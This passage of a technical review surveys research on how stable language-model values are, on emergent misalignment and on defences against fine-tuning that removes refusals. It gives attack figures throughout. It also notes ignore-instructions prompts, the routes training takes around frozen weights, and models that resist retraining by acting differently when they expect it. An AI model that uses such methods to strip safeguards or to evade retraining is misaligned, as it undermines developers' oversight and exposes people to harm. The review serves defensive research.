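4. further pretraining

A method counted as successful if it moved a score by about as much as countries typically differ on that value. The researchers assigned the fourth level, without testing it, to any value that none of the other methods moved enough. The survey covered 106 models, but they assigned levels for only two small ones, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

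They checked these predictions on a second dataset. In both models, achievement, hedonism, self-direction, benevolence and conformity needed only a prompt, as predicted. The other five values were less tidy:

| Value | Llama, predicted | Llama, found | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Prompt |
| Stimulation | Prompt or fine-tuning | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Prompt |
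| Universalism | Reasoning | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Security | Reasoning | Fine-tuning | Prompt | Prompt |
| Tradition | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Pretraining | Pretraining |

The paper gives two different predictions for stimulation in Llama, and its total counts the prediction of fine-tuning. By that count, 14 of the 20 predictions (70%) were right. But prompting was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so predicting "prompt" every time would have been right in 85% of them.

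Predictions that a value would fall in the fine-tuning level were especially inaccurate, with only one of five correct. One reason is that the researchers also assigned a value to this level when prompting had worked but fine-tuning moved it much further. In Qwen, for example, they assigned power to this level even though prompting had moved it by 0.330, more than the 0.275 that was enough to put conformity in the prompting level.

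Tradition is the only value that resisted prompting in both models, but the margin is small. In the second round, prompting moved Qwen's tradition score by 0.194 and its conformity score by 0.215. The threshold fell between the two, so tradition was labelled as needing pretraining and conformity as needing only a prompt. The second round was also only partly new, because its preference-training figures are identical to those in the first.

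### Values that models defend against criticism

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, studied ten much larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They wrote dilemmas that set one Schwartz value against another. For example, a plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism sets security against self-direction. In one test, they invited the models to criticise a value. Another model then rated each answer from −2 (critical of the value) to +2 (supportive).

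Six values proved redirectable, meaning that all ten models accepted the invitation and criticised them: stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. The researchers call the other four comparatively protected:

| Value | Average rating when invited to criticise | Models that stayed neutral or supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | +0.79 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.57 | 10 of 10 |
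| Benevolence | +0.24 | 5 of 10 |
| Security | +0.03 | 5 of 10 |

The protection looks real for universalism and self-direction but weak for the other two. It also seems to apply only to the models' abstract statements about a value. In a separate test, the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by a single supreme principle. In all 20 cases, the value they named became the model's top priority. This was true even of power, which had ranked ninth in one model and tenth in the other. Universalism had ranked second in one and first in the other, so a short instruction displaced one of the best-protected values.

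The two studies also differ on which values resist change. Tradition was the hardest value to shift in the two small models, but it was among the easiest to get the ten large models to criticise. The large models defended universalism well, yet a prompt was enough to shift it in both small models. These results don't directly contradict each other, since shifting a survey score is different from getting a model to criticise a value. But they don't give developers a reliable ranking of values by how hard they are to change.

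Neither study is an adversarial test. Both used standard prompts, and nobody searched for the most effective way to change a value or measured the minimum training needed to change one, so the results can't be used to calculate a resistance ratio.

Resistance to change that nobody chose is also unreliable. If tradition really is hard to shift in a small Qwen model, the cause might be its pretraining text or the way the survey measures tradition. Either way, the developer can't transfer that resistance to honesty, and the next version of the model may not have it. In the survey of 106 models, value profiles shifted between releases in the same family. A model may also resist retraining, for example by behaving differently when it expects to be retrained, but that isn't a structural safeguard.

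### How training history affects stability

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, demonstrated this with political opinions. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States give different answers, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on various mixtures of the two. Their agreement score was

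agreement with Democrats = answers matching Democrats ÷ answers matching either party

Training had two or three stages, and the mixture could change between them. Some models therefore favoured Democrats throughout, while others began neutral or favoured Republicans and switched later. The researchers then tried to push each model towards the other party in five ways. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the model's preferred party that changed to the other party's answer. These are the rates for models that ended up favouring Democrats after two stages:

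| Attempt to change the answers | Began neutral | Began Democratic | Began Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that attributes the other answer to a source | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt that orders the model to ignore earlier instructions | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Steering vector added to the activations | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Scaling back the last training stage | 13% | 1% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on the other party's answers | 29% | 26% | 37% |

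The models that had switched sides looked the most stable in the first three rows. But when the researchers partly undid the last training stage, 59% of those models' answers flipped, compared with 1% for models that had favoured Democrats from the start. Presumably the earlier preference was still in the weights. Under further fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups was modest after two stages of training but much larger after three, at 83% against 28%.

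A developer who tested only with prompts would therefore have picked the wrong model as the most secure. The results suggest teaching a protected value in the first stage of post-training and avoiding any later stage that conflicts with it. However, flip rates measure change after a set amount of interference, not how much more effort it would take to break the more stable preference. Even in models that had been consistent throughout, further fine-tuning flipped about a quarter of the answers.

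How firmly a preference held also depended on the kind of training used to remove it. Liu and colleagues compared three common methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, could bring any of the 11 starting models back to an even balance. The training examples only had to be somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one, left more of the original preference in place. A strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.
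- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, sometimes couldn't restore the balance with any mixture. It learns by comparing the rewards of several answers from the model, so it may have little to learn from if the model nearly always gives the same one.

A preference's resistance to reinforcement learning offers little protection against an attacker with the weights, who would use supervised fine-tuning instead. A developer who tried to remove the preference with reinforcement learning might still conclude that it was almost permanent.

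The steering vector in this study is also the closest thing here to a location for political leaning. It changed some answers in every group of models but left most unchanged. All of the tests were multiple-choice surveys, so they can't show whether a model with a partisan lean would also, for example, summarise a politician's speech unfairly.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's values can also shift unintentionally, through training that has nothing to do with them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

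The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance, according to Nadaf (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments that did not produce the misalignment. One used secure training code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and what the examples implied about the person writing them seems to have mattered.

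The model's behaviour on Nazis and medicine changed, although none of the training examples mentioned either. This is evidence that values are coupled, which matters for any attempt to protect some of them from change.

One explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and narrow training strengthens a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicted and influenced the misalignment.

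Nadaf tested a similar idea on Qwen 2.5 14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. These differences gave a small set of directions that overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure was 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

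That is strong evidence that the directions affect misalignment, but the intervention also kept the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, so it may have stopped the model from taking on any bad character. The result also comes from a single model. In that model, insecure code produced no more misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material, whereas Betley and colleagues found that it produced more in GPT-4o.

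Timing mattered a great deal. Removing the directions from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along those directions during training left misalignment almost unchanged (26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction). This suggests that finding a value's direction and blocking changes to it in the weights may not protect that value.

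Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to a generally evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data, using the activations of the model before the harmful training:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the average training activation

After training, models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship between the two.

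One study found that different training data can produce different internal changes. Removing a misalignment direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the medical-advice model's misalignment to 15.28%.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Harmful training may strengthen a character that the model already represents, with the strongest effect on prompts that resemble the training data. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues found that datasets in that format produce similar directions. Li and colleagues' account seems the better explanation at present, because it holds across several models and predicts where the damage will be worst. It might let a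 company check, before a customer fine-tunes a model, which protected commitments are closest to the customer's data. But the correlation concerns how harmful answers are in general, so someone would need to test whether it also holds for particular commitments.

A single misalignment score could easily miss damage to a protected value. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways. *Conditional misalignment* finds that three common remedies can each leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but becomes misaligned when a prompt contains certain cues. The remedies are mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable in context.

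Training data that looks harmless can also cause emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues note that Woodruff reported this effect in 2025 after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A developer would leave customers free to change that sort of preference. In Qwen 2.5 32B, training on such tastes and training on bad medical advice produced very similar misalignment directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.80.

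Political leanings can spread through data that looks even less suspicious. Liu and colleagues had their partisan models answer school maths problems, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same leanings, even though their training data contained no opinion questions. A fine-tuning service that screened customers' data for harmful content would probably accept both the maths answers and the recorder solos.

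## Freezing or fencing off the parameters found

If a commitment depends on certain weights, the most direct way to protect it is to find those weights and freeze them during later training. Nobody has found a part of the network used only for safety, so any set of weights a developer freezes will probably miss some that matter, or include some that customers need to train. Researchers have still tried freezing weights, along with less strict methods that limit how the weights can change.

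### Elastic weight consolidation

The idea is older than chatbots. A network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reduced it by making the weights that mattered most for the old task harder to move. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

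loss = loss on new task + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (w − w_old)²

Here w_old is the weight's value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters overall. F is the weight's importance, which estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises as that weight moves away from its old value. Calculating F requires only gradients, so it takes little compute even for large models. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for important weights and for weights that have moved further.

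Suppose λ is 2 and two weights each move by 0.3. A weight with an importance of 10 adds 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.009, so training will mostly change the less important weight. Freezing is the extreme case, where the penalty for moving is infinite for some weights and zero for the rest.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Restricting changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. The network could do both when each weight was restricted according to its importance. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found much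 less forgetting, though learning was slightly slower.

The method relies on there being many settings of a large network's weights that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one. The digit tasks didn't reward the network for forgetting, but harmful fine-tuning does. Having many solutions then helps the attacker, who needs only one setting that keeps the penalty low and stops the model from refusing.

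### Freezing Llama 2's safety weights

Wei and colleagues tried outright freezing on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on a few examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. This is the share of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
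|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights cut harmful compliance by more than half. With 100 examples it hardly helped, and freezing almost half of the weights made no difference. If a commitment counts as broken once the model complies with more than half of the harmful requests, 10 examples were enough to break it in the unprotected model and 50 were enough in the most heavily frozen one. That is little protection for a model that can no longer update two-thirds of its weights, especially since the training data was harmless.

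Freezing two-thirds of the weights leaves more than 2 billion trainable. A typical LoRA addition to the same model has fewer than 20 million trainable parameters, which is more than enough to remove refusals.

### How training gets around a constraint

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen parameters. This is plausible because an unfrozen layer can learn to cancel what a frozen one adds to the residual stream.

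Two other explanations fit the table. The safety scores may have missed some weights that matter, particularly ones that can replace each other. Or the frozen weights may work as before but receive different inputs, because earlier layers have changed.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. A researcher could give the fine-tuned model's frozen weights the same inputs they received before fine-tuning. If the refusals came back, the problem was the inputs. If they didn't, the researcher could search the fine-tuned model for safety-critical weights again and undo the fine-tuning of any newly important ones. If the original refusals then returned, that would point to a new route.

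The best evidence so far comes from Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, while penalising any change in one layer's activations on a few harmful prompts. Without the penalty, 67.8% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. The figure was 76.8% with the penalty on layer 2, 55.9% with it on layer 30, and 5.8% with it on layer 32, the last layer. So leaving the last two layers free was enough to restore most of the harmful behaviour.

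Limiting how far the weights could move didn't work either. In another test, their total distance from the original weights stayed below 1, whereas harmless training moved them more than 2. Harmful answers still rose from 8% to 73% between steps 60 and 600, while the distance shrank slightly. Lu and colleagues then restricted a LoRA addition to rank one and fixed one of its two matrices at random values. Training restored harmful behaviour in every trial. If a random direction is enough, a developer can't make a complete list of dangerous directions to block.

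Their own defence therefore ignores the route and holds the destination in place. It penalises changes to the final layer's activations on eight harmful prompts:

loss = loss on customer's data + λ × average squared change in the final activations

This reduced harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%, averaged over four tasks, with no loss of performance on them. A single prompt worked almost as well as eight, because the model's final activations for different kinds of harmful requests lie close together.

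That helps a company that wants to protect every refusal, but it's discouraging for one that wants a protected tier. If anchoring one bomb-making question also protects the refusal to write insults, the resistance ratio stays near 1. The anchor also covers only the activation from which the model picks the first token of its reply, so it may protect the same shallow kind of refusal that ordinary safety training produces. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly stop adversarial prompts.

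### Safe LoRA and SaLoRA

Other methods leave every layer trainable but restrict the direction of the change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair a LoRA addition after the training has finished, without any extra data:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's weights. Call the difference V.
2. Use V to build a matrix C that picks out the directions in which alignment moved the weights.
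3. Multiply the LoRA change ΔW by C, and calculate the cosine similarity between the result and the original ΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

In an invented example, each change to the weights consists of two numbers, alignment moved the weights along the first axis, and the similarity threshold is 0.35. A LoRA change of (3, 4) projects to (3, 0). The similarity between the two is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the change stays as it is. A change of (1, 4) projects to (1, 0), and the similarity is only 0.24, so (1, 0) replaces the original change.

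The exact projection is C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues mostly use VVᵀ ÷ ‖V‖, which is about 250 times faster to compute and did slightly better in their comparison. These are their results for Llama 2 7B, which originally failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests:

| Fine-tuning data | Not refused, ordinary LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
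| About 50,000 harmless examples | 86.7% | 6.7% |

The middle row is the most useful because the customer also had a legitimate goal. In that case, Safe LoRA changed the updates to only 7 layers, and the summary quality score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the original model's 34%.

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the projection may have erased most of the fine-tuning. The researchers projected every layer, and the result matched the original model almost exactly in harmfulness and general quality. The faster version of C rescales the change as well as selecting directions, so it can shrink an update to almost nothing.

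On Llama 3 8B, with the mixed summary data, Safe LoRA cut the failure rate from 20.6% to 10.3%. Adding some safety examples to the training data did slightly better, at 8.5%. Safe LoRA also relies on the assumption that changes along the alignment directions are safe, which is hard to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that those directions matter for everything the model does.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, do nearly the opposite. They record each layer's outputs on about 300 harmful prompts with refusals and find the 32 strongest directions, U. During training, a fixed filter then removes anything the LoRA addition would write along those directions:

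W′ = W_fixed + CBA, where C = I − UUᵀ

After training on harmless Alpaca data with SaLoRA, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of harmful requests, compared with 23.7% with ordinary LoRA and 15.7% with Safe LoRA. SaLoRA's filter makes learning harder, so the method also needs carefully chosen starting values for the matrices A and B. Without them, the model did worse at common-sense reasoning than it did with ordinary LoRA.

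### How well they work for other researchers

Two groups have since retested both methods, though each was promoting a rival. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, used 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. This is how often the models then complied with harmful requests:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% |
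| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA worked very well on one model and not at all on the other. Its threshold may explain part of this difference, since Marchenko Breneur and colleagues left the competing methods at their default settings. CSULoRA also starts from the difference between aligned and base weights, but it shrinks the suspicious parts of an update gradually instead of cutting them off. It kept most of the improvement in following instructions on Llama and all of it on Gemma.

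The other retest appears in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026). After harmless maths training on Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time with ordinary LoRA, 3.9% with Safe LoRA and 6.6% with SaLoRA. A developer would be unwise to trust a published figure for either method without repeating the test on their own model.

### Freezing combinations of weights

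Kim and colleagues revisit freezing and give a new explanation of why it fails. Suppose a refusal depends only on the sum of two weights, a + b. Freezing only a doesn't protect the refusal, because training can still change b. Freezing both protects it but leaves nothing to train. If the developer instead describes the pair by its sum and difference, freezing the sum protects the refusal, and training can still change the difference.

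Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for whole matrices. It records a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, uses SVD to find the main directions U of those inputs, and rewrites the weights in those coordinates as WU. It then scores each new coefficient by the size of its gradient on refusals, freezes the top 10%, and trains the rest on the customer's data. For Llama 2 7B, the preparation took under 10 minutes and the training took 39 minutes.

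They trained that model on school maths problems, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaging over plain requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing neurons found by Wei and colleagues' method | 15.8% | 40.3% |
| Freezing by gradient, ordinary coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
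| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing weights by gradient, which worked fairly well without the new coordinates. The new coordinates helped more in a version of Llama 2 that Kim and colleagues had safety-trained themselves. Freezing 10% of that model's weights lowered attack success from 53.8% to 34.0% in ordinary coordinates and to 14.7% in the new ones.

The new coordinates don't fully separate refusals from other work. The frozen part accounted for 53% of the activation energy on safety examples but also 36% on maths problems. The amount frozen also made oddly little difference. 6.8% of attacks succeeded when the researchers froze 1% of the coefficients, and 5.6% succeeded when they froze 20%.

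All of this training data was harmless, so the results concern accidental loss of safety. Ordinary freezing worked much better here than in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, which also used harmless data, but the two experiments used different training tasks and safety tests. Neither result shows that freezing would preserve safety if someone trained the model on harmful examples.

Freezing whole layers is simpler. As Kim and colleagues describe it, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed freezing the middle layers it had identified and training the others. But a later replication couldn't find a unique set of such layers, and the experiment with layer 30 suggests that later layers left trainable could undo whatever the frozen ones preserve. This defence might slow accidental loss, but it seems unlikely to stop a determined customer.

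Two other recent methods intervene during training. *SPARD* (2026) measures the loss on a batch of safety examples after each ordinary training step, and corrects the weights if that loss is too high. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each update so that chosen layers' outputs on a set of recorded harmful prompts stay the same.

All of these experiments use broad collections of harmful prompts and are meant to preserve refusals in general, so none of them tests a protected tier. A developer could instead choose what to freeze, or calculate SaLoRA's filter, using only refusals about nerve agents, and then measure how much training it takes to remove those refusals and how much it takes to remove refusals to write insults. This experiment would need few resources and would give an actual resistance ratio.

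### Who has to obey the constraint

Every method in this section restricts the training procedure, so it works only if whoever runs the training applies it. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose any of these methods, and its customers can't switch them off.

Companies' actual practice is less clear. A survey of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the fine-tuning services they offered in late 2025. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon. OpenAI allowed it for the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, but not for GPT-5. Google allowed it for models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best at the time. Anthropic's and Google's services had safety mitigations, according to the survey, but its comparison doesn't describe them. Those models are now well out of date, and the services may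 have changed too.

Keeping the best model out of the service is a crude safeguard, but it probably helps, because a customer who breaks a weaker model's refusals gets only that model's abilities.

Developers can also screen the training data, but Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that checking examples one at a time can't reliably stop misuse, because the harm may lie in what the examples teach together. If each example is harmless by any reasonable standard, a better filter has nothing to find, and a stricter one mostly rejects honest customers' data. The recorder solos, the partisan models' maths answers and the 100 Alpaca examples that broke Llama 2 were all individually harmless in this way.

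A developer can make the screening somewhat more sensitive. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks harmless-looking examples by their activations in a safety-sensitive layer. In tests that trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked riskiest, rankings from layer 13 were the best at picking out data that weakened refusals. This method catches examples that a check for harmful wording would miss, but it still scores each example separately.

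Constraints on the update have an advantage here because they don't require anyone to recognise bad data. But they protect only the behaviour that the developer's safety examples represent, so a service also needs to test the finished model, including on requests unlike those examples. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may be able to adapt to it. A published average over standard datasets is weak evidence about that risk.

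Someone who has open weights can train the model without the constraint, so the protected commitment is no harder to remove than before. Even SaLoRA's filter is merged into the LoRA matrices when training ends, so it doesn't limit the next round of training.

According to the Future of Life Institute, seven of the eight developers had released the weights of at least one model by late 2025, and none of those releases had safeguards designed to resist tampering. To protect a commitment in a model whose weights are released, the developer has to make those weights harder to retrain.

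## Training refusals to survive later fine-tuning

The developer of an open-weight model at least chooses the weights that everyone else starts training from. Two models that behave identically at release may differ a lot in how easily an attacker can change them, so researchers have looked for starting weights that make harmful training fail and, ideally, still let harmless training work.

### Rehearsing the attack

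One approach is to fine-tune copies of the model as an attacker would, then adjust the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well on them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which later researchers often compare their own methods against. It assumes that the attacker can change the weights freely but can run only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps, because someone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could train a model without safeguards instead.

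TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which doesn't need to resist tampering. It then looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low if the model still works well without an attack. It combines the usual loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the residual stream on that text. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

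The objective has two levels because one training process runs inside another. The inner loop imitates the attacker and changes only copies. The outer loop changes the weights that the developer will release. One round goes like this:

1. The program picks several simulated attackers with different training data.
2. Each attacker fine-tunes its own copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. The program measures L_TR on each attacked copy, works out which change to that copy's weights would lower it, and averages these changes.
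4. It works out which change to the original weights would lower L_retain.
5. It applies both changes to the original weights and throws the copies away.

As a shortcut in the last step, TAR takes the change that would have helped the attacked copy and applies it to the original. Finding the ideal change would require tracing how each original weight affects the outcome of all 64 steps, which may not be feasible for a large model.

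Suppose, with mostly invented numbers, that one original weight is 2.0 and the attack moves its copy to 1.5. At 1.5 the gradient of L_TR is 0.5, and at 2.0 the gradient of L_retain is −1. Using the real biosecurity settings of λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1, and a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

2.0 − 0.1 × (4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1)) = 1.9

In the next round, the attacked copies start from 1.9. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds to protect limits on knowledge and 100 to protect refusals.

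The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers made the obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's loss, the loss shot up for the first few steps but soon fell and stayed low. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its predictions on hazardous text over many possible tokens. This eventually stopped the simulated attacker throughout its 64-step run.

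### TAR's results

For the main tests, Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to lack hazardous knowledge in one subject at a time. They attacked it in 26 ways for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, with 500 steps of fine-tuning by default. The attacks varied the data, learning rate (the size of each training step), optimizer and batch size, and whether all the weights changed. These are average scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%:

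| Subject | Hazardous questions, no protection | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no protection | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

An earlier method called RMU lowered the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9%. TAR kept the score far lower after the attacks.

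However, an average over 26 attacks overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's protection varied against LoRA-type methods and against some learning rates unlike those in the attacks simulated during training. The gap is serious because LoRA takes little compute and is very common. They also show that a developer can patch particular weaknesses, but an attacker can choose a method after the last patch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found the same kind of overfitting to the simulated attack in other defences, mostly on image models.

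TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5% of harmful test prompts, and the TAR version complied with 63.9%. If complying with more than half of the prompts counts as breaking a commitment, the attacks broke both. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, which is a large loss for a small improvement in refusals.

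The knowledge limits also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That average excludes the exam subjects most closely related to the protected one, where scores probably fell further.

A developer can aim TAR at one commitment by choosing the data for the simulated attacks, and the results on three separate subjects show that this works at least for knowledge. But L_retain only preserves what the model can already do. The objective doesn't reward the model for staying easy to train on other things, which a protected tier also needs. A natural extension would be to add simulated customers to the inner loop and reward the model when their training succeeds. For example, a customer could try to remove the refusal to write insults while an attacker tries to remove the refusal to help with nerve agents.

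### Scrambling harmful representations

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy the material on harmful topics that ordinary safety training leaves in a model. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model on three aims at once:

loss = loss on harmless text + α × (difference between harmful activations and random noise) − β × loss on harmful text

The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The second pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise in every layer, so that later layers receive little usable information. The third makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

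They fine-tuned the protected models on harmful questions and answers, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The weakest attack used 1,000 examples and a low learning rate, and the one in the last column used 10,000 and a higher rate:

| Protection for Llama 2 7B | Before attack | Weakest attack | Much stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
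| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Full RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The noise term provided nearly all of the protection against the stronger attack. Additional safety training made the model easier to corrupt with the weakest attack, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training lost its effects faster.

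RepNoise did less well in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, where a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful prompts after they attacked it. Rosati and colleagues report that the method doesn't reduce general ability and leaves the model trainable on harmless tasks, so its side effects seem much milder than TAR's.

They also report that the defence covers kinds of harm left out of its training, as long as they come from the same dataset. This breadth could be a problem for a developer who wants only some refusals to be harder to remove, since scrambling the activations for nerve agents might also protect the refusal to write insults. The developer would have to include insults in the harmless text and check that this confines the scrambling to nerve agents.

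Circuit breakers also change the activations on harmful text, but they push them away from the original activations instead of towards noise. Tamirisa and colleagues, who test the method under the name representation rerouting, describe it as training the new activation on a harmful input to be at right angles to the old one. Any later layers that relied on the old direction to write a harmful answer no longer receive it. The model's conversation score barely fell, from 8.1 to 8.0, and the model resisted adversarial prompts while its weights stayed fixed. After fine-tuning attacks, however, it complied with 84.8% of harmful prompts, more than the model with ordinary refusal training. A developer can choose which topics to reroute, but for open weights that choice has little value if fine-tuning reverses it so easily.

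### Training under perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training makes the model practise refusing while something interferes with its activations. An inner search finds the small disturbance δ that does most to stop the model from refusing, and an outer step trains the weights to refuse anyway:

minimise over weights θ: the largest loss on refusals, over all disturbances δ of size at most ρ

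The hope is that later fine-tuning will shift the activations in a similar way, and that a model trained with such shifts will keep refusing. The inner search takes less compute than TAR's because it doesn't have to run a whole fine-tuning attack.

A method called Vaccine applies this idea to harmful fine-tuning, but the evidence that it works is poor. In the RepNoise experiments, it reduced harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 after the weakest attack, which used 1,000 examples, but made no difference when the same attack used 10,000. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* tested it on a fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's examples were harmful. On maths data, 23.6% of Llama 2's answers to malicious prompts were harmful with Vaccine and 23.9% without it. On film reviews, Vaccine raised Gemma 2's figure from 40.8% to 51.7%.

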